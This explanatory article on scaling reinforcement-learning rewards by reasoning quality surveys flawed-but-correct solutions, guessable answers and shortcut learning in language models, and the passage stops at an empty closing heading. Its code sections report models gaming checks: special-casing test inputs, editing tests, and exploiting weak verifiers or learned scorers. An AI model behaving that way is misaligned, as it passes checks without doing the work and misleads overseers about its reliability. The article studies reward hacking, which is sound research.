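# Scaling rewards by reasoning quality in policy-gradient training, and the risk of rewarding right answers reached by luck or error

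## How models are trained on checkable answers, and what scaling by quality would change

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers now use it widely to teach large language models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, because a program can check the final answers to many such problems. The model writes out its reasoning and states an answer, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and so does a calculation that contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer. One proposed remedy is to scale the reward for a right answer by an estimate of how sound the reasoning was.

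### From a right answer to an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model samples one token after another until the response ends, and the complete response, including its reasoning and final answer, is called a *rollout*. Because the sampling is random, the same problem yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong, and training makes use of those differences.

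The rules for checking answers can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model of that name, gives a representative set. On a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Multiple-choice science questions are scored the same way, and for programming problems the checker runs the code against test cases. The company also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but that reward concerned only layout. Proofs have no final answer to compare, and DeepSeek left them out of its 26,000 mathematics problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

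A reward of this kind, which depends only on whether the final answer passes the check, is an *outcome reward*, written $o$ from here on. The oldest rule for turning it into a change in the model is REINFORCE, which comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a single rollout $y$ on a problem $x$, the update follows

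$$g = R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes the response $y$ when given $x$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The reward $R$ is a single number that multiplies this gradient.

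So the size of the reward weights the sample. A rollout with reward 1 gets a full step towards being more likely, one with reward 0.2 gets a fifth of that step, and one with reward 0 contributes nothing. A negative reward makes the rollout less likely. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same weight applies to every token, including those in a wrong step. When the reward is just $o$, the update is the same as discarding every rollout with a wrong answer and training the model to imitate the rest, including any mistakes in their reasoning.

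Williams proved that, on average, updates of this form point in a direction that increases the expected reward. When the reward is $o$, the expected reward is the probability of a right answer. Flawed reasoning that reaches right answers also raises that probability, so the algorithm is working as designed when it reinforces such reasoning, and any correction has to be made in the reward.

### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

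Raw rewards make the updates noisy. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten. Under the formula above, each correct rollout raises its own probability, while the one failure, which carries the most information, contributes nothing. The standard fix is to subtract a *baseline*, the expected reward on that problem, and weight each sample by the difference, called the *advantage*. In this example the baseline is 0.9, so each correct rollout gets a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one gets −0.9. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline lowers the variance of the updates without changing their average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular response. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so a constant weight on every response cancels out.

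*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for simulated robots and video games, and developers later applied it to language models. PPO usually works with a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in a response. These predictions serve as the baseline and allow a separate advantage for each token. PPO's innovation is to limit how far the policy is pushed by each batch of samples. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so it helps to make several updates from the same batch, but doing that with the plain formula often damages the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. Once that ratio passes a limit (typically 0.8 or 1.2) in the direction the advantage favours, pushing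 it further no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this limit, known as clipping, averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the version with no restraint.

For a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and its estimates are hard to get right because a long chain of reasoning may later revise or contradict its early steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, drops the critic and keeps the clipping. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem (16 in DeepSeek's case), uses their mean reward as the baseline, and divides each reward's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how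 they estimate advantages and restrain updates. All three take the reward as given, so a trainer can change it without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Scaling the reward by the quality of the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers produces its rollout in two parts: first the reasoning $z$, then the answer $a$. By the time it writes the answer, the reasoning has become part of its input. The log-probability splits accordingly:

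$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z).$$

An outcome reward tests only $a$, and then applies the result as a weight to both terms. The proposal is to treat the reasoning as the input to the answer and to ask separately how good an input it was. A scorer reads the reasoning and assigns a *quality score* $q$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the *quality-scaled reward* is the product

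$$R = o \times q.$$

With scaling by quality, a wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, however good its reasoning looked, while a right answer gets a reward between 0 and 1. The expected reward becomes the probability of a right answer multiplied by the average quality score among right answers. A model can increase it by answering correctly more often or by reasoning better when it does. It can also exploit the scorer by writing reasoning that the scorer overrates.

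Suppose a cook buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 14 eggs, and the problem is to find how many are left. One rollout computes 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 14 = 46. Another drops the carried ten and computes 5 × 12 = 50, then borrows without reducing the tens digit and computes 50 − 14 = 46. The first error makes the result ten too low and the second makes it ten too high, so this rollout also ends at 46. It is a *flawed-but-correct solution*, meaning that the final answer is right but the reasoning is invalid. Two more rollouts each make only one of these errors and end at 36 and 56. Suppose also that the scorer gives the sound solution 1, the solution with both errors 0.2, and each solution with a single error 0.5, all scores invented for illustration. The last two columns show each reward minus the group mean.

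| Rollout | $o$ | $q$ | $o \times q$ | Advantage with $o$ | Advantage with $o \times q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, answer 46 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Both errors, answer 46 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| First error only, answer 36 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second error only, answer 56 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Under the outcome reward, a solution with both mistakes earns as much as one with neither, and more than one with a single mistake. But the mistakes may not cancel when the numbers change. If the cook uses 20 eggs, the subtraction needs no borrowing, so the second mistake doesn't occur and the same habits give 30 instead of 40.

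The scaled reward separates the two right solutions, but scaling alone does not make the flawed one less likely. A reward of 0.2 is still positive, so without a baseline it would make the flawed solution more likely, only more slowly. Training makes that solution less likely here because a better rollout in the same group raised the average reward to 0.3. If all the other rollouts had been wrong, 0.2 would have been the highest reward in the group, and training would have reinforced the cancelling errors.

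### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were scoring reasoning before the current wave of reasoning models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps. The team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and asked human annotators to read solutions with correct final answers and mark any wrong step. One version of the model learned by imitating human-written solutions. Another was given only five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer. The first got 22.3% of answers wrong and the second 23.5%. Among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 19.8% of the second's. The annotators often disagreed, and the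 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only solutions where both annotators found an error, and 31.7%, which counts those where at least one did. One flawed solution, to a problem about changing face masks, states that "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the correct total of 12.

Learned scorers helped considerably. When a scorer chose among 96 sampled solutions, the model that started from the five examples and trained on answers alone had reasoning errors in 12.4% of its right solutions. The best system, which started from imitation and then trained towards a scorer's preferences, reached 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work. The starting point mattered a great deal, since a model that started from imitation and then trained on answers alone reached 3.7% with the same kind of selection. Surprisingly, a scorer trained only to predict whether the final answer would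 be right agreed with human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right results. Their reinforcement learning sampled many solutions, kept some and trained the model to imitate those. Every weight was therefore 1 or 0, so the experiment supports using a scorer but did not test scaling the reward by its score.

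In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a much stronger scorer, a *process reward model* (PRM) that scores single reasoning steps. They trained it on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition-style problems. Its score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, a number between 0 and 1 that could serve directly as $q$. Given 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

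Those figures count right answers, so they do not show how often the chosen reasoning was sound. A smaller controlled experiment in the same work is more relevant. Lightman and colleagues trained scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM produced a better scorer than labels from answer checking. Lightman and colleagues attributed the gap to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which answer checking marks as correct. But they had deliberately shown their human labellers mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the human data contained comparatively few solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, which are the ones a quality-scaled reward most needs to catch. They also did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

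In 2025, outcome-only reward became the standard as research groups began replicating the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. That paper reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards alone went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek chose not to use learned scorers on reasoning tasks, whether they judged answers or steps, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. It also suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning might limit what a model can discover. If so, that is a reason not to use scorers that mark down sound but unfamiliar reasoning. By May, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) already listed step-level rewards among directions for further work.

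Interest in quality scores returned within the year. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) argued that outcome rewards mask flawed reasoning and that training should verify the reasoning as well. Several designs followed in 2026, not all of which multiply the reward by a quality score. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) adds a weighted reward for verified claims in the reasoning to the reward for accuracy. In *SEVA* (2026), which concerns fact attribution, a correct label earns about 0.28 with poor reasoning and about 1.13 with good reasoning, whereas a plain outcome reward would give 1 in both cases. DeepSeek's objection still applies to any of these designs that relies on a learned scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step-level supervision to GRPO, but grants that process reward models learn from imperfect labels and that a policy trained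 directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better.

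## How models reach right answers by wrong routes, and how often

A quality score can change training only where right answers rest on bad reasoning, so its value depends partly on how often that happens. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The studies used different definitions of a flaw and problems of very different difficulty, and some answers are much easier to guess than others.

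### Six kinds of flawed-but-correct solution

The most detailed classification comes from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with PPO on an outcome reward, and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of ways faulty reasoning had reached right answers. Four PhD students then checked the solutions by hand, sorted the flawed ones and described any that the list didn't cover. The final classification has six types of flaw, and one solution can contain several.

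| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0. The true solution is $x = 2$, so no harm results. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | "Simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which happens to give 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Checks that $n^2 + n$ is even for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it even for every $n$. |
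| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves an equation to get $x = -827$, then writes the correct $x = 73$ on the next line. |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which turns out to be true. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. |

The two errors in the egg calculation would fall under outcome irrelevance, which includes errors that cancel each other. Coincidentally right answers are more common than one might expect because a final answer often omits most of the work behind it. In some contest problems, the answer is $m + n$, where $m/n$ is a probability in lowest terms. A model that wrongly derives 9/20 instead of 7/22 still answers 29. In another problem, a point goes through the same transformation six times, and the model must find where it started. The outcome-trained model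 reversed the transformation only twice but still got the right coordinates, because applying the transformation twice returns the point to where it was.

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solution that doesn't rule out $x = 0$ needs one more line, and a lenient marker might not deduct anything. A solution with a miracle step can't be repaired, because no argument connects the work to the answer. The most common type in the table is also one of the mildest, so the overall rate of flawed solutions depends heavily on how strict the marker is.

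### Where a miracle step gets its answer

To test whether the model could produce the right answers without a derivation, the researchers made it answer with no written reasoning. They extracted its 64 most likely answers to each problem with beam search, which tracks the most probable outputs instead of sampling at random. The right answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems that the model had solved with a miracle step and 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

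Random guessing would not come close to these rates, even with 64 attempts. Answers on AIME, the American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different numbers picked at random would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

The researchers considered several explanations. The competition problems seem too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down, since it got fewer than 20% right in a single attempt even when it did reason. The answers are also hard to guess blindly, because those on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, include formulas, intervals and functions. If the model had used clues in the question to narrow the range of answers, its guesses should have done much worse on OlympiadBench than on AIME, but the rates were similar. Memorisation therefore remained a likely contributor. The model may have seen some of the problems with their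 answers during its original training and fallen back on a remembered answer when its derivation failed.

The evidence for this is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of it could reflect rough calculation instead of memory. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the guesses also included 807, 808 and 810. More importantly, the experiment did not vary what the model had seen in training. Problems with readily available answers may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being of a familiar type, which could produce both the successful guesses and the miracle steps. A causal test would compare similar problems that the model had and had not seen in training.

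Whether the model remembers the answer or estimates it may not matter much to a trainer, because either way the model can earn the outcome reward without working through the derivation.

### How often it happens

Human annotators judged 403 right answers from the outcome-trained Qwen3-4B and found flaws in 152 of them, or 38%. When these answers are pooled with those of a second model, trained on rubric scores, the rate was 14% on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and 53% on OlympiadBench. Uesato and colleagues had found errors in 11% to 20% of right solutions to grade-school problems.

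Models make such errors even before reinforcement learning. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed about 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any such training, with Anthropic's model Claude as the judge. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the right answers. In one of the paper's examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit. The problem is to find the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model's solution begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. The scale should tilt even if all the coins were genuine, with 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the model's deductions from the tilt are worthless, although its final answer of two weighings is right.

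A separate audit after GRPO training found flaws in 8% of right answers, but this one used test problems, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of training. Ye and colleagues caution that Claude's verdicts cannot fully replace careful human judgement, particularly on subtle unsupported jumps in reasoning.

Larger models make these mistakes too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tested four leading models of 2025 on a set of 32 questions. Human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

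These are not general error rates, because the researchers chose questions that had already produced flawed successes. The small Qwen model had reached the right answer to each question at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Each of the four models answered each question only once. Many of the flaws were gaps in justification. For example, on a geometry problem with four points on a line, all the models overlooked some of the possible orders of the points. The annotators sometimes struggled to assess o4-mini's reasoning because it wrote so little, which may have raised its rate.

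The highest rates of right answers with flawed reasoning come from olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual audit by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those from o3-mini were fully correct. None of those from o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 were. These models are now old, and olympiad problems normally require a proof, which leaves much more room for error than a short calculation.

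The broadest measurement for newer models is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026), which covers 3,528 solutions from eleven models to competition and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A solution counted as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was designed to test with a search, a guess or a remembered formula. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of right answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, 11.0% from Kimi-K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference point, had the highest rate, at 44.1%.

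Models again took more shortcuts on harder problems. Across right and wrong answers, 2.2% of solutions contained a shortcut on easy textbook-style problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones. Claude Opus followed the same trend until version 4.8, whose rate was 35.2%, up from 20.4% for version 4.7.

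A shortcut in this sense can still be sound reasoning. In one of the paper's main examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, tested nearby candidates and multiplied them until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct. A scorer that judged only soundness should give this solution full marks.

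The detector takes a majority vote among three models, none of which judges its own solutions. It agreed with PhD-level experts on about 75% of a labelled sample, missing 39% of the shortcuts they had found and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but with those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut, and the measured rate would then be too high. The detector flagged few solutions to easy problems, which suggests that its false-alarm rate is lower there. Even so, reported rates of 10% or 20% could be either too high or too low.

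The team also told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts, but allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Right answers without shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. So on problems this hard, the models mostly used shortcuts in place of derivations they could not produce on request. On some competition problems, however, banning shortcuts increased the number of properly derived answers, which suggests that the models had sometimes used shortcuts when they could have produced a derivation.

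### How the form of the answer sets the odds

A simple calculation helps to explain why the flawed share grows with difficulty. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the probability $p$ of a right answer into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g.$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer, and $p_g$ is the probability that it reaches the answer some other way when that reasoning fails. The share of right answers reached by a flawed route is the second term, $(1-p_r)p_g$, divided by $p$. If $p_g$ is 5%, that share is about 1% for a model that reasons successfully on 80% of its attempts and 31% for one that succeeds on only 10%. If the question has four options and $p_g$ is 25%, the shares are 6% and 69%.

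On a multiple-choice question with $k$ options, a random guess is right with probability $1/k$. Wang and colleagues estimated how much guessing adds to a real score by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. Before reinforcement learning, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 31.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. On that assumption, it knew about 15% of the answers and guessed another 17% correctly, so 53% of its right answers were guesses. On two sets with four options, the shares were 30% and 23%. The assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two options will guess better than $1/k$.

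Questions without listed options can also have guessable answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in MATH-7.5K, a common training set of mathematics problems, by form. They called an answer bounded if a random guess of the same form would match it at least 0.5% of the time. Of the 7,399 answers they could extract, 55.95% were bounded.

| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess of that form is right |
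|---|---|---|
| Choice from a short list | 0.62% | 20% |
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Anything else | 44.05% | about 0 |

Most of these problems have bounded answers, but few are easy to guess. Averaged over the whole set, a random guess of the right form is correct about 1.5% of the time. Some answers are especially common, so a guesser can do somewhat better by always answering 2, which is right on 2.69% of the problems. The ten most common answers together account for 20.6% of the problems. Wang and colleagues present that figure as the accuracy of picking among the ten at random, but a random pick would be right only a tenth as often, about 2% of the time.

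Even low rates can matter in training, because the trainer samples each problem many times. If all 16 rollouts on a problem with a small whole-number answer were independent random guesses, at least one would be right 54% of the time. If only one is right, GRPO gives it a large advantage. Bounded answers are most common among the easiest problems, making up 69% of them, compared with 46% of the hardest.

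The form of the answer may also affect how often models take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found the lowest rate of shortcuts, 16%, on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, even though it is among the hardest benchmarks they used. The rate on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam was 42%. They suggest that a formula is harder to search for than a whole number, but they treat this as a pattern, not an established cause.

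### Medicine, search and code

Medical training data often comes as multiple-choice questions. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on such questions alone. They report that it could pick the right letter after completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning, though they did not measure how often. The reward also scored format, length and repetition, but not the medical argument.

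Search agents, which query a search engine several times before they answer, have more routes to a right answer. Wang and colleagues trained agents that could search up to four times, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference exactly. An agent could therefore waste most of its searches, come across the right name and receive the same reward as one that had searched well. This is inferred from how the reward works, without a count of how often it happens. Wasteful searching also doesn't necessarily mean flawed reasoning, because the last page the agent finds may fully support its answer.

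In programming, a submission can pass its tests by special-casing, which means recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs without solving the general problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents hard programming problems, let them see and edit most of the tests, and hid the rest. On 145 well-posed problems, special-casing was rare, occurring in 0.7% of submissions from OpenAI's Codex, 2.1% from Anthropic's Claude Code and none from Google's Gemini CLI. No special-cased submission passed the hidden tests. Another nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. On those, Codex special-cased four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

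On 20.7% of the well-posed problems, Claude Code took a subtler shortcut, writing a program that would handle many inputs but not all, for instance by computing the answer for small cases and returning a fixed value for large ones. Three of these programs passed every visible and hidden test. Claude Code passed every test on 64 problems in all, so about 5% of its full passes were the programming equivalent of a right answer reached by flawed reasoning.

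In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what models do when an honest solution cannot pass. They altered tests to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring a prime-number checker to reject 7, and instructed the models to follow the task. A model could therefore pass only by violating that instruction, for example by special-casing 7 with a line of code that returns "false". When they changed one expected value in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. These figures include cases where the model edited the tests, although OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing on the SWE-bench tasks.

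Because the tasks were impossible by design, the rates do not show how often special-casing occurs in ordinary work. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Changing only the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on a version of LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests. The prompt with the lowest rate told the model to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks.

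## What outcome-only reward does to flawed reasoning over training

Sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Training samples each problem many times, so flawed routes might fail often enough to lose out overall and fade without any help from a quality score. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. ("Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" is the field's name for training on outcome rewards.)

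### Why sound reasoning wins on average

Take a single problem and sort the rollouts into sound and unsound reasoning. Let $s$ be the share of sound rollouts. Let $a$ now be the probability that a sound rollout ends in the right answer, and $b$ the same probability for an unsound one. The key assumption is that $a$ is greater than $b$, which Wen and colleagues justify by the knowledge and logic that a model picks up in its original training. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the mean reward is the overall rate of right answers:

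$$\mu = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses settle at $\mu$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so the average advantages are

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma} \;\text{ (sound)}, \qquad \frac{b-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{s\,(a-b)}{\sigma} \;\text{ (unsound)}.$$

If both kinds occur and $a$ exceeds $b$, the first is positive and the second negative. The average update therefore favours sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

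Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$. The mean reward is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Sound rollouts have an average advantage of +0.84 and unsound ones have −0.56.

But each rollout's own advantage depends only on its answer. It is +1.04 if the answer is right, whether the reasoning was sound or flawed, and −0.96 if the answer is wrong. Unsound reasoning has an average advantage of −0.56 (0.2 × 1.04 − 0.8 × 0.96) because four out of five unsound rollouts end in a wrong answer, and only those rollouts train the model away from it.

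Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the problems used in training. They also accept that the assumption can fail. A model may hold a false belief that happens to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce it. They suspect something like this explains why a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning alone mixed languages and wrote hard-to-read reasoning.

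A positive average advantage may also do little for sound reasoning that is rare. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean. Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs, so every rewarded rollout was sound. Training mostly raised the probability of valid proofs that were already common, and almost never raised that of the rarest. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when each had a few attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had hundreds. He et al. think the cause is probably how the optimiser applies the updates, since GRPO's formula doesn't favour common proofs.

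### Luck and shortcuts

The theorem puts all unsound reasoning into one class, but some unsound methods reach the right answer more reliably than others. Some succeed by luck. For example, the two errors in the egg problem cancel only for some numbers. Over many problems, such a method fails more often than it succeeds, so the penalties outweigh the rewards. A shortcut that reliably produces the right answer keeps earning rewards.

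Suppose the unsound 60% of rollouts in the same example consists of poor guesses (50% of all rollouts), which are right 5% of the time, and a shortcut (10% of all rollouts), which is right 95% of the time. Together they still succeed 20% of the time, so the mean reward is still 0.48 and the theorem's two averages are unchanged.

| Reasoning | Share at start | Rate of right answers | Average advantage at start | Share once guesses have faded | Share much later |
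|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 90% | +0.84 | 75% | 35% |
| Poor guess | 50% | 5% | −0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 95% | +0.94 | 24% | 65% |

The last two columns come from a simple model in which each kind of reasoning grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its success rate minus the current mean reward. The final column shows the results after eight times as much training as the one before it.

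At the start, unsound reasoning as a whole has an average advantage of −0.56, as the theorem requires, but the shortcut has the highest advantage in the table. In the first phase, the guesses disappear and the share of sound reasoning almost doubles. By then the mean reward has just passed 0.90, the success rate of sound reasoning, so the average advantage of sound reasoning turns negative. Most of the remaining unsound rollouts use the shortcut, so $b$ has overtaken $a$. Training has therefore made the theorem's assumption false, although it held at the start.

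This second phase is slow because the shortcut's advantage is only five percentage points, and real training may end before it gets far. If common solutions gain more than rare ones, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, sound reasoning also starts with an advantage. But a shortcut can spread for a while even if it succeeds less often than sound reasoning. One that succeeded 60% of the time would become more common until the mean reward reached 0.6.

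Training can favour a shortcut over attempting a derivation even when every derivation completed without error gives the right answer. Wen and colleagues define sound reasoning as accurate logic that leads to the true answer, so a derivation with a slip in it counts as unsound. This definition puts $a$ close to 1 almost automatically, and a shortcut could then match the success rate of sound reasoning but hardly exceed it. However, a model can't simply decide to reason without mistakes. Training can change how often it attempts a derivation and how often it tries something else. If attempted derivations succeed 60% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, training favours the shortcut. This would also help explain why models take more shortcuts on harder problems, where more derivations go wrong.

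*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) sets a stricter condition for building tasks in which training should produce shortcuts. The best reward available outside the rules must exceed the best available within them. A 0-or-1 outcome reward can't meet that condition on a problem with a sound solution, because the sound solution already earns the maximum. Under such a reward, a shortcut gains its advantage by succeeding more often than sound reasoning does.

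An experiment with search tools suggests that a misleading pattern must be fairly consistent before a model learns it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Spurious Tool Use*) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction to the factual questions during training, and to mathematics problems afterwards. The model searched the web on 23.4% of the mathematics problems with the instruction and 1.7% of the same problems without it.

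In that run, the instruction had appeared only with factual questions. Searching increased by about 12 percentage points when 80% or 90% of the instruction's appearances were with factual questions, and by between 0 and 2 points at 70% and below. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, for 30 training steps, so the exact threshold may not carry over to other training. A needless search also differs from a reasoning error because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly, which is why an outcome reward does so little to discourage needless searches.

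The same experiment showed that learning a task well can make a shortcut more likely. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose during training, and it learned the false link between the instruction and searching. In contrast, its accuracy on mathematics hardly improved, and similar cues for running code had no clear effect.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a weak check produces shortcuts. In its task, a model reads descriptions of trains and must state a rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak checker tests only whether the output labels those trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name passes. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

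The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. The weak-checker copy's two scores rose together until around step 250. After that, its score from the weak checker kept rising while its score from the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap. As in the three-way example, the model made real improvements at first and relied mainly on the shortcut later, although this is only one run with each checker.

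Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 of these tasks. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5-nano produced 368. Half of GPT-5-nano's shortcuts were on the hardest 250 tasks, where it found a real rule only 3% of the time. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13. The models thought not to have been trained on checkable answers produced none. The team concludes that this training causes the shortcuts, but two Olmo models that had it also produced none, and OpenAI's training methods are only presumed.

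### Evidence that reasoning improves

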